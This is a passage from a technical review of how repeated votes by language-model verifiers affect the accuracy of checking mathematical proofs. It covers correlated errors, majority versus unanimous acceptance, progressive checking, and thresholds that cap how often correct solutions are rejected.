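These limits are optimistic because they assume that most correct items never lose a vote. If those items instead have q = 0.98, and 10% of wrong items have q = 1, precision under unanimous acceptance peaks at about 0.81 with 15 votes. After that, extra votes mostly remove correct items, so the wrong items that always pass make up a growing share of the accepted items. Precision drops to 0.69 with 50 votes and keeps falling towards zero. Removing those wrong items requires a verifier that makes different mistakes, which is why people build panels of different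 models or prompts.

### Ladha's theorem and the effective number of votes

In political science, Krishna Ladha extended Condorcet's theorem to correlated votes in 1992, showing that a majority can still outperform its members if the votes are not too strongly correlated on average. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) proves that a suitable voting rule converges on the right answer if the average covariance between voters shrinks as the group grows. Repeated votes from one verifier do not meet that condition, because the covariance between any two of them equals the variance of r across items, however many votes are taken.

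How weak must the correlation be? Let μ be the average of r, which is the accuracy of a single vote, and suppose it is above one half. From here on, let ρ be the correlation between two votes being right, taken over all items. Cantelli's inequality limits the chance that a quantity with variance V falls at least d below its average to V/(V + d²). With many votes, the share of right votes has average μ and variance ρμ(1 − μ), and the majority can be wrong only if that share falls to one half or less. Requiring the chance of this to be at most 1 − μ, the error rate of one vote, gives

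ρ ≤ (1 − 1/(2μ))²

If single votes are right 90% of the time and the correlation between them is at most 0.20, a majority vote over many votes is guaranteed to be at least as accurate as one vote. At 80% accuracy, the limit is 0.14. Above these limits, majority voting may help or hurt. In Iyengar's first example, single votes are right 67.8% of the time, which gives a limit of 0.07, but the actual correlation is 0.64. Majority accuracy falls to 60% as votes are added.

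A common way to summarise correlation is the effective number of votes. The average of k correlated votes has the same variance as the average of a smaller number of independent ones:

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

If each pair of votes has correlation ρ, n votes are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. This formula comes from the statistician Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling. The equivalent number of independent votes can never exceed 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, five votes are equivalent to 1.67 independent ones, and a million are equivalent to just under two.

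Most measurements of correlated errors come from panels of different models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers classify 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. At that correlation, nine votes are worth 2.18 independent ones, and adding more models could not raise this above about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Grouping the items by how much human annotators disagreed about them explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy, so the pairs that the models got wrong were mostly not the ones that people disagreed about.

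Other panels give similar figures. *SynthAVE* (2026) estimates that 21 combinations of model and prompt provide about 2.6 effective votes, with a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten models provide 3.51 effective votes, and the estimate is no higher when all ten agree.

The effective number of votes describes the variance of the vote share, but developers usually care about errors. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, 2026) shows that accuracy can improve while the effective number barely changes. Seven models voted on whether each of 3,241 pieces of code was correct, and Shu replaced one vote at a time with the result of running a fifth of the available tests. The effective number changed by only −0.04, with a confidence interval that included zero, but accuracy rose by 1.82 percentage points. The whole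 gain came from the 16% of items on which the models had split 4–3, because changing one vote cannot overturn a wider majority.

### What two labelled votes per item reveal

Measuring q for every item takes many votes. Yi Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, shows that two votes on each item in a labelled set are enough to estimate the first two moments of r. The share of votes that are right estimates μ, the average of r. The share of items on which both votes are right estimates ν, the average of r². Together, μ and ν give the correlation, ρ = (ν − μ²)/(μ(1 − μ)).

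Many different sets of items have the same two moments, and majority voting can do better on some than on others. Yi Liu finds the best and worst cases for every number of votes. A set with at most three distinct values of r is always enough to reach either extreme, because the only constraints are that the shares add up to 1 and that the two moments match. A computer can therefore find both bounds quickly for any finite number of votes. A developer can also bound the TPR and TNR by running the same calculation separately on the correct items and the wrong items.

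Three votes need no computer search. A majority of three is right with probability 3r² − 2r³, so its average accuracy is 3ν minus twice the average of r³. Only that third moment is unknown. Since r(r − a)² and (1 − r)(r − b)² cannot be negative for any r between 0 and 1, their averages cannot be negative either. Choosing a and b well gives the tightest possible limits on the third moment, and these lead to

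lowest accuracy = ν + 2(μ − ν)²/(1 − μ)

highest accuracy = 3ν − 2ν²/μ

The upper and lower bounds on the accuracy of three votes are never more than 12.5 percentage points apart. In Iyengar's first example, a single vote is correct with probability μ = 0.678, and two votes on the same item are both correct with probability ν = 0.599. The accuracy of three votes must then lie between 0.638 and 0.739, and the true value is 0.655. A developer with only two votes per item could not have known whether a third would help, because the interval contains the single-vote accuracy.

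Improvement is certain if the two votes split (one right, one wrong) on more than twice as many items as they both get wrong. When μ is above one half, this is equivalent to ρ < 1 − 1/(2μ). The limit for many votes, derived above, is much stricter because it is the square of this one. At 90% single-vote accuracy, three votes are sure to help if ρ is below 0.44, but a very large vote is sure not to hurt only if ρ is at most 0.20.

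Yi Liu tried the method on yes-or-no judgements, such as whether two questions ask the same thing. Llama 3.1-8B, run twice on each question pair at temperature 2, was right both times on 2,868 pairs, wrong both times on 966, and split on 2,310. After allowing for sampling error, these counts implied that using three votes would raise accuracy by at least 0.70 percentage points. A third vote on 1,024 of the pairs gave a gain of 3.22 points. Qwen2.5-7B, judging at temperature 0.2 whether a sentence answers a question, gave two different answers on only 0.6% of items. Three votes can change accuracy by at most half the disagreement rate, which in this case is 0.3 points.

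When voting improves accuracy, it may only be removing noise that the setup introduced. When Yi Liu randomly varied the wording of the prompt, three votes from Phi-4-mini scored 81.2%, higher than one vote did. But a single vote with one plain prompt scored 84.3% on the same items.

Two moments constrain accuracy much less tightly when the number of votes is very large. In the limit, an item with r = 0.501 counts as right and one with r = 0.499 counts as wrong, though replacing one with the other barely changes the two moments. Suppose single votes are right half the time and ρ is 0.01, so that r is close to one half for most items. The bounds on accuracy are half a percentage point apart for three votes and 99 points apart for unlimited votes. In Iyengar's example, the unlimited-vote accuracy could be anywhere from 0.52 to 0.84.

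Accuracy can also change direction as votes are added. Items with r near one half respond slowly to extra votes, so they affect accuracy little at first and account for most of the later change. Yi Liu's companion paper, *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026), includes a set of items in which 60% have r = 0.8 and 40% have r = 0.3. One vote is right 60% of the time. Accuracy rises to 62.4% with three votes and 63.0% with five, then falls back towards 60% as the majority becomes almost always wrong on the items with r = 0.3.

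A developer who stopped measuring at five votes would see only the rise in accuracy. Yi Liu proves that J votes on each labelled item are enough to determine majority accuracy for every odd number of votes up to J. Beyond J votes, two sets of items with identical vote counts can differ in how accuracy changes. Labelling more items reduces sampling error but cannot distinguish the two sets.

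## Experiments with one model grading the same proof many times

Whether majority or unanimous voting works better on real proofs depends largely on how often a flawed proof gets most but not all of the votes. Huang and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared the two rules directly, and several other groups have tested majority voting on similar proofs.

### The proofs and their grades

Huang and colleagues used three datasets. One of them, IMO-GradingBench, comes from *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) and contains 1,000 solutions by Google's models to problems from a set of 30 at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Human experts marked each solution from 0 to 7. Roughly a quarter fall into each of four classes: correct (7 points), almost correct (4 to 6), partly correct (1 to 3) and incorrect (0). Huang and colleagues ran most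 of their experiments on 300 of these solutions, after checking that GPT-5-mini scored about the same on the 300 as on the full set.

For *Hard2Verify* (2025), Pandit, Xu and colleagues at Salesforce collected 200 solutions to 80 recent competition problems, written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Expert annotators, who had the official solutions, spent more than 500 hours marking all 1,860 steps. A step counts as wrong if it contains a mistake or builds on an earlier mistake, and a solution counts as correct only if every step is correct.

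Huang and colleagues built the third dataset, QiuZhen-Bench, from 1,054 problems in university competitions and doctoral qualifying exams. Language models wrote the proofs and GPT-5 graded them, so a score on this dataset measures how closely a weaker model agrees with GPT-5, including where GPT-5 is wrong.

The verifiers judged whole solutions at temperature 1.0, with the same prompts on all three datasets. The measures were true positive rate, true negative rate and balanced F1.

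The prompt tells the verifier to forgive small errors, but a proof needs 7 points to count as correct, and an almost correct proof with minor errors gets 6. A verifier that follows the prompt will therefore accept some proofs that are counted as incorrect. Stricter voting rejects more of these proofs, and those rejections are scored as correct, so the results probably overstate its benefit somewhat.

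### Majority voting against unanimous acceptance

On the 300 proofs, balanced F1 rose steadily with the number of votes under unanimous acceptance and hardly changed under majority rule. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the low probability of finding an error in a flawed proof. If each vote on a flawed proof has a 20% chance of finding the error, a majority of twelve accepts the proof 98% of the time, but all twelve accept it only 7% of the time. They also argue that false alarms are rare, because current models usually reason soundly before they point to an error. After this result, they left majority voting out of their later experiments.

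Unanimous acceptance across twelve votes raised balanced F1 from 0.78 to 0.87 for GPT-5-mini and from 0.52 to 0.77 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small open-weight model.

These results differ greatly from the independent model's predictions. If every correct proof had GPT-5-mini's average acceptance probability for correct proofs (0.923) and every wrong proof its average for wrong ones (about 0.325), a majority of twelve would reach a balanced F1 of 0.97, and unanimity would reach only 0.55 because it would keep just 38% of correct proofs. Unanimity's measured balanced F1 was 0.87, which requires keeping at least 77% of them. Most correct proofs must therefore have q very close to 1, while a small number are rejected repeatedly.

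### Checking the proof in parts

Repeating the same check is only one way to give a verifier more chances to find an error. Huang and colleagues compared three procedures, all of which reject a proof if any check fails:

- Simple verification repeats the check of the whole proof n times.
- Vertical verification cuts the proof into chunks of at most k lines and checks each chunk once. The model sees the problem and the full solution for context, but its instructions are to look for errors only in the given chunk.
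- Progressive verification starts with one check of the whole proof. If the proof passes, the procedure splits it in half and checks each half, then splits the halves and checks the quarters, and so on. A proof that fails in one round drops out before the next. One setting limits the number of rounds and another sets the smallest chunk size.

The main experiments used progressive verification with three rounds and a minimum chunk of six lines. A 48-line proof would get at most seven checks: one of the whole proof, two of 24-line chunks and four of 12-line chunks. A proof with an obvious error would usually need only the first check.

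The table gives GPT-5-mini's results on IMO-GradingBench. The TNRs for one vote are the values that the other two figures imply.

| Procedure | Proofs | TPR | TNR | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote | 1,000 | 0.917 | 0.661 | 0.768 |
| Progressive | 1,000 | 0.850 | 0.816 | 0.833 |
| One vote | 300 | 0.923 | 0.675 | 0.780 |
| Progressive | 300 | 0.857 | 0.842 | 0.849 |

If a quarter of the 1,000 proofs are correct, progressive verification rejects about 116 more wrong proofs than a single vote does, but also about 17 more correct ones. It raises precision from 47% to 61%.

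Progressive verification did about as well as twelve votes on the whole proof. GPT-5-mini scored 0.85 with progressive verification and 0.87 with twelve votes, while Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 0.79 and 0.77. Progressive verification used about a fifth as many tokens as twelve votes with GPT-5-mini and under a third as many with Qwen3-30B-A3B. Part of the reduction came from dropping rejected proofs early, which the twelve-vote runs did not do. Vertical verification was less consistent, and its benefit depended more on the dataset. With GPT-5-mini, the simple and progressive procedures both used tokens more efficiently than longer reasoning.

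In Huang and colleagues' tests, strong and weak models had similar true positive rates and differed mainly in their true negative rates. Weaker models gained more from progressive verification but also wrongly rejected more correct proofs when using it.

Judging each step of a proof separately can lead a model to reject many correct proofs. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025), Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, divide each proof into steps, judge every step separately and accept the proof only if all the steps passed. They compared the majority of five such verdicts with the majority of five ordinary judgements of the whole proof. On 429 graded competition proofs, judging by steps raised precision from 74% to 89% but lowered the share of correct proofs accepted (TPR) from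 79% to 36%. Accuracy fell from 89% to 85%.

Two differences probably explain why the loss was so much larger than the one Huang and colleagues measured. First, the published figures imply that GPT-OSS-120B already rejected about 92% of wrong proofs when it judged them whole, so step-by-step checking had few errors left to find, whereas GPT-5-mini had missed about a third in single votes. Second, three rounds of progressive verification allow at most seven vetoes, while step-by-step checking allows one at every step of a proof that may have many more steps than that, and each veto is another chance to reject a correct proof.

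In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have a model rewrite the proof as short modules, each with its own premises and conclusion, then check each module separately. Another call to the model reviews the objections and keeps only the ones that matter. They ran this procedure and a plain grading prompt eight times each on Hard2Verify with GPT-5.4 mini, and counted a step as wrong if any run flagged it. Both methods found around 90% of the wrong steps, but the modular one raised fewer false alarms per proof.

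Some researchers now use unanimous acceptance to score other models. In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026), Fang, Hua and colleagues count a solution as correct only if none of eight reviews by the same model finds a substantive error. Any false rejections lower the scores of the models they are comparing. Unanimous acceptance can reject too many correct solutions for some uses. When Nie and colleagues capped the share of correct solutions that a verifier may reject, unanimous acceptance over 16 votes often exceeded the cap.

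### Majority voting in other experiments

Pandit and colleagues also found that majority voting brought no meaningful gain. They ran gpt-oss-20B, a smaller OpenAI model, 32 times on each solution at its lowest reasoning setting. They then repeatedly drew between 4 and 16 of these runs and took the majority verdict on each step. Balanced F1 stayed close to that of a single run. One run at the highest reasoning setting reached a balanced F1 of 70.9%, compared with 59.7% at the lowest.

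Their explanation is that a verifier has to work through a proof in order, so one careful reading is more useful than many hurried ones. Shared mistakes would produce the same result, since a majority vote cannot correct an error that most votes miss. Pandit and colleagues tested 29 verifiers and found that the weak ones fail in this way, by accepting nearly every step. GPT-4.1's scores imply that it accepted 98% of correct steps and 86% of wrong ones. If its sampled votes accepted wrong steps at that rate, at least 72% of the wrong steps would have q above one half, and a majority vote with enough samples would accept all of those.

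A stronger verifier can still accept wrong proofs, even with majority voting. Mahdavi and colleagues asked GPT-5, at a high reasoning setting, to judge 48 proofs that GPT-OSS had written for two of the hardest problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. All 48 were wrong, but GPT-5 accepted seven. Neither taking the majority of five judgements nor adding a correct solution to the prompt fixed this.

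In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), where the model gives a mark out of 7, a majority vote over 16 samples did slightly worse than a single sample. The 16 marks usually agreed, and the errors came mainly from the model consistently marking too generously. In one published example, all 16 samples gave full marks to a proof that the human grader had given 5, so requiring unanimous acceptance would not have caught the error either.

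All four groups agree that majority voting does little for proof grading. The evidence for unanimous acceptance is thinner, because neither Pandit and colleagues nor Mahdavi and colleagues report testing it. Mahdavi and colleagues did notice that at least one of the sampled judgements often identified the mistake, which is when a veto helps. They had the model compare its own judgements of a proof and pick the best one. On 204 competition proofs, this raised GPT-OSS-120B's precision from 46% to 54% and lowered its TPR from 99% to 91%, as a stricter threshold would tend to do.

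Changing the prompt had a much larger effect on precision and the true positive rate. With the same model, the same 204 proofs and a majority of five votes, replacing a balanced grading prompt with one that requires rigorous justification of every step raised precision from 46% to 94% and lowered the true positive rate from 99% to 45%.

Extra votes were more useful for choosing the best of several proofs. Mahdavi and colleagues had models judge each of eight candidate proofs many times and picked the one with the highest average score. The choices improved up to about 32 judgements per proof and then levelled off. This is consistent with the results for majority voting. If a flawed proof has q = 0.7 and a correct one has q = 0.95, a majority vote will usually accept both, but with enough votes the correct proof will have a clearly higher share of acceptances and be chosen.

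### When the graders were wrong

When a strict rule rejects proofs that human graders marked correct, some of those proofs do contain real errors. Huang and colleagues examined 70 IMO-GradingBench proofs that graders had given full marks but progressive verification had rejected. They called an objection critical if it identified a serious error or a gap that would be hard to fill, minor if it concerned a typo or an easily fixed slip, and nonsense if the model had misunderstood the problem or made an unfounded criticism.

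| Verifier | Rejections reviewed | Nonsense | Minor | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 |

One proof received 7 points even though it relies on the false claim that, beyond some point, no perfect power lies strictly between two consecutive squares. Every cube that is not itself a square lies between two consecutive squares, as 8 lies between 4 and 9, and there are infinitely many such cubes. The rest of the proof depends on this claim. Another proof, for a problem that asks for all functions satisfying an equation, gives five that work but never shows that there are no others.

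On the full benchmark, GPT-5-mini with progressive verification rejected 15% of the proofs that the graders marked correct, or about 37 of 250. If half of those 37 contain critical errors, as in the sample of 20, the verifier was right to reject that half, and its false rejection rate falls to about 8% (19 of some 231 correct proofs).

This correction does not show how much of the loss came from the stricter procedure. A single vote already rejected about 21 of the 250 proofs, and progressive verification, which begins with the same check, rejected about 17 more. The extra strictness caused almost no loss if the critical errors are mostly among those 17, but as much as first appeared if they are among the 21. Huang and colleagues describe the fall in TPR for stronger models as largely an illusion caused by the grading, but their review does not separate the two groups.

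The drawback is real for Qwen3-30B-A3B, since 18 of its 20 objections were nonsense. Nearly half of GPT-5's objections were to minor errors, and these were also faults because the prompt told the model to forgive such errors.

Huang and colleagues classified these objections themselves, and a higher count of critical errors makes their method look better, so there is some reason for caution. One of their published examples also appears to contain a mix-up. GPT-5's objection concerns the sign of a coefficient A₁₂, but the proof printed with it has no such coefficient.

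The review was also limited to proofs that the graders had marked correct and the verifier had rejected, so it could only raise the verifier's measured accuracy. If graders missed serious errors in these proofs, they probably also missed some in proofs that the verifier accepted. Those acceptances would be false, and the true TNR would be lower than the measured one.

Other evidence suggests that human grades for proofs are unreliable. Mahdavi and colleagues cite an estimate that the human labels in the Open Proof Corpus, a large collection of graded model-written proofs, are about 90% accurate. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with those labels 88% of the time, so the researchers concluded that the collection could no longer measure strong verifiers. Huang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about their own benchmarks and then tested the voting rules inside systems that solve problems.

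## Experiments that cap the share of correct solutions rejected

Unanimous acceptance did well on balanced F1, which treats rejecting a correct solution and accepting a wrong one as equally bad. For someone searching for a rare correct proof, rejecting it is worse, because it may be lost for good, while accepting a wrong proof only wastes a reader's time. Nie and colleagues at Stanford therefore capped the share of correct solutions that a verifier may reject at 0%, 5% or 10%. They then measured how many wrong solutions it could reject within the cap, and unanimous acceptance usually fails by this standard.

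### How many solutions an expert has to read

In this setting a human expert reads every solution that the verifier accepts. The average number read for each correct one found is the reciprocal of precision:

reviews = 1 + (1 − p)(1 − TNR) / (p × TPR)

The 1 is the correct solution, and the fraction is the number of wrong ones accepted along with it. Suppose 5% of solutions are correct and the verifier rejects 5% of the correct ones, so that p = 0.05 and TPR = 0.95. With no verifier, the expert reads 20 solutions for each correct one. A TNR of 38.4% reduces this to about 13.3, and a TNR of 70.4% to about 6.9. In the experiments below, ordinary voting reaches the lower TNR, and a method that Nie and colleagues propose reaches the higher one.

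The number of reviews per correct solution found is a bad target on its own. A verifier that rejected 99% of wrong solutions and half of the correct ones would require only 1.4 reviews per correct solution found, but it would lose half the discoveries. The cap excludes such verifiers. It also keeps TPR within a narrow range, so any large reduction in review time must come from a higher TNR.

### The solutions and the votes

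Nie and colleagues used three sets of solutions:

- Putnam100 has 50 official solutions to problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for North American undergraduates, and 58 wrong solutions by three language models. Human experts confirmed that the 58 were wrong. Every correct solution in this set is an official one and every wrong one is machine-written, so differences in style may have affected the votes.
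- Hard2Verify has the same 200 competition solutions that Huang and colleagues used, with five labels changed from correct to wrong after a recheck. That leaves 37 correct solutions and 163 wrong ones.
- FirstProof-Eval has 94 solutions, by people and by AI systems, to 20 problems from mathematicians' own research. Of these, 35 are correct.

The expert annotators had missed an error in one of the five relabelled solutions, which concerns a rectangle cut into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner. The error is the inference that every cut must therefore run right across the large rectangle. One counterexample has three pieces, one along the top and two side by side below it. The cut between the lower two stops where it meets the top piece, and no point is a corner of all three.

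The verifiers were GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5-mini, both well behind the best models of 2026. Nie and colleagues chose weak models to imitate research problems that are too hard for the verifier to solve. The verifiers were told to require a rigorous olympiad solution on Hard2Verify but to accept an expert's sketch on FirstProof-Eval.

Each verifier voted 64 times on every solution. Nie and colleagues then ran 2,000 trials, drawing 16 of the 64 votes at random each time and applying several rules to them. One rule, the tuned threshold, tries every possible threshold on the 16 votes and keeps the one with the highest TNR within the cap. A rule that broke the cap scored a TNR of 0. Shurui Liu explains in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) that a zero means the cap could be met only by accepting every solution.

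The caps are coarse because the sets are small. A 5% cap allows the verifier to reject two correct solutions on Putnam100 and one on each of the other sets. A 10% cap allows five on Putnam100 and three on each of the others.

### What each rule achieved

The table shows the average TNR, in percent, at the 5% cap.

| Solutions and verifier | One vote | Unanimous acceptance | Unanimous rejection | Tuned threshold |
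|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100, GPT-OSS-120B | 0 | 0 | 19.7 | 38.4 |
| Hard2Verify, GPT-OSS-120B | 54.4 | 1.8 | 33.3 | 69.2 |
| FirstProof-Eval, GPT-OSS-120B | 0 | 0 | 29.8 | 35.9 |
| Putnam100, GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 34.6 | 58.1 |
| Hard2Verify, GPT-5-mini | 66.3 | 82.9 | 50.9 | 82.9 |
| FirstProof-Eval, GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 32.3 | 42.6 |

Unanimous rejection stayed within the cap in every test but accepted at least half of the wrong solutions in nearly all of them. The tuned threshold beat both forms of unanimity in five of the six tests. It could not have done worse than either, since both are among the thresholds that tuning can select.

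Relaxing the cap to 10% raised the tuned threshold to 45.5% on Putnam100 with GPT-OSS-120B and to 75.4% with GPT-5-mini. Unanimous acceptance still failed to meet the cap in every trial on Putnam100 and FirstProof-Eval. On Hard2Verify with GPT-OSS-120B, its TNR averaged 45.6% with a standard deviation of 38.8 points, which implies that it met the cap in a little under 60% of trials and rejected about 79% of wrong solutions in those trials.

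At the 0% cap, rejecting a single correct solution exceeds the limit. With GPT-OSS-120B on Putnam100, even requiring unanimous rejection broke the cap in every trial, which means that each time all sixteen judgements rejected at least one official solution. The only vote threshold that would accept such a solution is one that accepts every solution.

### Why unanimous acceptance breaks the cap

If every correct solution passes each vote with probability 0.99, a unanimous vote of sixteen accepts only 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 85% of them and rejects 15%. To stay within the 5% cap, the verifier would need to accept correct solutions with a probability of at least 99.7% per vote.

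The loss is smaller if the rejections fall mostly on a few solutions, but real verifiers often rejected too many correct solutions even without extra vetoes. On Putnam100 and FirstProof-Eval, a single vote from either model rejected more than 5% of correct solutions on average, and adding vetoes can only increase that share.

GPT-5-mini on Hard2Verify is the exception. A single vote met even the 0% cap there, so the model did not reject any of the 37 correct solutions in the recorded votes. A veto therefore rejected no correct solutions, and requiring sixteen acceptances raised the TNR from 66.3% to 82.9%. The relabelling may have helped, because if the five solutions had kept their original labels, one rejection of any of them would have broken the 0% cap.

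### Why more votes stop helping

Nie and colleagues also tested the tuned threshold with up to 64 votes per solution, taking the votes in the order they had recorded them. With GPT-OSS-120B and a 5% cap, going from 16 votes to 64 lowered the TNR on Putnam100 from 41.4% to 39.7%, a difference of one solution out of 58. On FirstProof-Eval, the TNR stayed at 35.6%.

The plateau arises because extra votes only improve the estimate of each solution's q, its chance of passing a vote. The 5% cap on Putnam100 lets the verifier reject at most two correct solutions, so the cutoff can be no higher than the third-lowest q among the correct solutions. However many votes the verifier casts, it can reject only the wrong solutions whose q is below that value. For GPT-OSS-120B, these were about 40% of the wrong solutions.

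### Voting on proposed errors

Since more votes on the whole solution do not help, Nie and colleagues changed what the model votes on. Their method, OSVerify, is based on the idea that checking a specific objection is easier than searching a long proof for anything that might be wrong. It has four steps:

1. The model splits the solution in two at a suitable point, then splits each half again, unless a part is already too small to divide. This gives up to seven overlapping pieces, counting the whole solution and the halves.
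2. For each piece, the model lists possible errors. It sees the problem and the full solution, and must say where each error is and why it would invalidate the solution.
3. The model then examines each proposed error 16 times, in separate calls, and each time labels it not real, minor or substantial.
4. The solution's score is the highest number of "substantial" votes that any one error received. The verifier rejects the solution if the score reaches a threshold.

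As under unanimous acceptance, one error is enough to reject a solution, but many votes must first confirm the error, so a single mistaken objection no longer causes a rejection. The table gives the TNR, in percent, at the 5% cap. The last column shows results with an error-checking model that Nie and colleagues had trained.

| Solutions and verifier | Votes on the whole solution | Votes on proposed errors | Votes on proposed errors, after training |
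|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100, GPT-OSS-120B | 38.4 | 70.4 | 89.6 |
| Hard2Verify, GPT-OSS-120B | 69.2 | 84.7 | 83.2 |
| FirstProof-Eval, GPT-OSS-120B | 35.9 | 58.0 | 62.3 |
| Putnam100, GPT-5-mini | 58.1 | 82.9 | not tested |
| Hard2Verify, GPT-5-mini | 82.9 | 85.7 | not tested |
| FirstProof-Eval, GPT-5-mini | 42.6 | 60.0 | not tested |

Nie and colleagues report that, with GPT-OSS-120B, their method leaves the expert an average of 46% fewer wrong solutions to read across the three sets. The same calculation for GPT-5-mini gives about 35%, with the smallest gain on Hard2Verify, where plain unanimity already worked well.

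The method makes many more kinds of model call than simple voting, so the two should be compared at equal token use. On Hard2Verify, GPT-OSS-120B proposed about 3.4 errors and used an estimated 187,000 tokens per solution, about half of them to vote on the errors. On Putnam100, with about 128,000 tokens per solution and a 5% cap, voting on whole solutions reached a TNR of 41.4%, voting on proposed errors 86.2%, and the trained version 94.8%. Nie and colleagues used the test solutions to choose the best of a range of settings for each result, so all three figures are somewhat inflated. But voting on proposed errors did at least as well as ordinary voting at every token budget they plotted, from 30,000 up.

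Nie and colleagues compared how well GPT-OSS-120B judges whole solutions and proposed errors on FirstProof-Eval, using AUROC. For whole solutions, this is the chance that a random wrong solution gets more rejecting votes than a random correct one, and the model scored 0.68. For proposed errors, it is the chance that a serious error gets more "substantial" votes than a minor or imaginary one, and the model scored 0.90. This suggests that proposed errors are easier to judge, but the two tests use different items, and GPT-6 Astra decided which proposed errors were serious, so the higher score may partly reflect agreement between the two models.

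Votes on errors also reach a limit, but a higher one. With a 0% cap on FirstProof-Eval, going from 10 votes per error to 30 raised the TNR from 38.7% to 56.5% for GPT-OSS-120B and from 13.6% to 52.3% for GPT-5-mini. With a 10% cap, a few votes were generally enough. No number of votes can reject a wrong solution if the model never proposes a real error in it. GPT-OSS-120B had already reached this limit on Hard2Verify, so further gains there would have to come from a better search for errors. When Nie and colleagues instead voted on objections from Barkallah and colleagues' modular method, the TNR on Hard2Verify rose to 94.4% at the 5% cap.

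Nie and colleagues trained the model with reinforcement learning on 1,687 proposed errors, rewarding it when its verdict on an error matched the label. Training helped most on Putnam100 at the 0% cap, where the TNR rose from 0 to 85.8%. More than 60% of the training examples came from other Putnam problems. On FirstProof-Eval, which the training data did not include, the gain at the 5% cap was about 4 points, and on Hard2Verify there was a slight loss.

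Stronger models have since used the method on real research. It found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints that Nie and colleagues gave it, and experts confirmed them. Shurui Liu reports that it found an error in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory, after twelve rounds of review by other AI systems had found none. These cases show that the method can catch errors other reviews miss, but they don't provide a false rejection rate. The preprints' main conclusions survived correction, so a verifier that rejected all 11 outright might have been too strict.

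### Choosing a threshold from labelled items

Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds in their main comparison using the same solutions they scored. A developer deploying a verifier has to fix the threshold before knowing which solutions are correct, and should therefore expect worse results. The reported standard deviations do not account for this difference, because they measure only the variation from drawing different votes on the same solutions.

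A threshold that just meets an error cap on one sample often breaks it on the next. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 points each and chose a threshold for each that kept the capped error at 5% or less in the sample. The true rate of that error was above 5% about half the time. Cross-validation, which estimates the error from repeated splits of the data, did no better.

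Their remedy is to leave a margin. For a voting rule it works as follows. The developer collects n correct items, has the verifier vote on each, and counts the rejections. The threshold may then reject at most r of the n items. If the true false rejection rate were above the cap α, the chance of seeing r or fewer rejected items would be at most

Σ C(n, i) × α^i × (1 − α)^(n−i), for i from 0 to r

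The developer picks the largest r that keeps this sum below a chosen risk δ. With a cap of 5% and a risk of 10%, a developer with 100 correct items may reject only one. The limit is five with 200 items and 40 with 1,000, so the allowed share of rejections gets closer to the cap as the sample grows. The developer sets the threshold using only correct items but needs some wrong ones to measure the TNR.

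With too few correct items, even r = 0 leaves too high a risk of exceeding the cap. Tong and colleagues give the minimum number as log δ / log(1 − α), where α is the cap and δ is the accepted risk of exceeding it. For a 5% cap, this is 45 correct items at a 10% risk and 59 at a 5% risk. None of the three test sets has 59 correct solutions. GPT-5-mini rejected none of the 37 in Hard2Verify, but its underlying false rejection rate could still be above 5%.

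Nie and colleagues tried this procedure with GPT-OSS-120B, using the version from *FactTest* (2024), a method for detecting false statements by language models. They set the thresholds on 100 correct solutions to Putnam problems outside Putnam100, accepting a 10% risk, and then applied them to Putnam100.

| Cap | What the model votes on | Rejects if | Correct solutions rejected | Wrong solutions rejected |
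|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Whole solution | Never | 0 of 50 | 0 of 58 |
| 5% | Proposed errors | All 16 votes confirm an error | 2 of 50 | 45 of 58 |
| 10% | Whole solution | At least 15 of 16 votes reject | 1 of 50 | 17 of 58 |
| 10% | Proposed errors | At least 15 of 16 votes confirm an error | 3 of 50 | 47 of 58 |

Voting on whole solutions could not be used at the 5% cap, because the procedure allowed only one of the 100 correct solutions to be rejected and at least two had been rejected in all sixteen votes. More votes would probably not have helped, since the q of those solutions must be close to 0. Voting on proposed errors kept its advantage, rejecting 78% of the wrong solutions. This result is the best evidence that the gain does not come from tuning on the test set, but it rests on one model and one competition. The test also included only 50 correct solutions, so two rejections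 are compatible with a true rejection rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%.

The guarantee also requires the labelled items and the new ones to come from the same source, so a threshold set on Putnam solutions carries no guarantee for research papers. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) describes an alternative for a stream of new items. The system accepts high scores, rejects low ones and sends those in between to a trusted judge, whose answers it uses to adjust both cutoffs. It also sends the judge some items that it would otherwise have accepted or rejected, because without those checks it could not detect that a cutoff was too lenient.

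### Why unanimity looked better on Olympiad proofs

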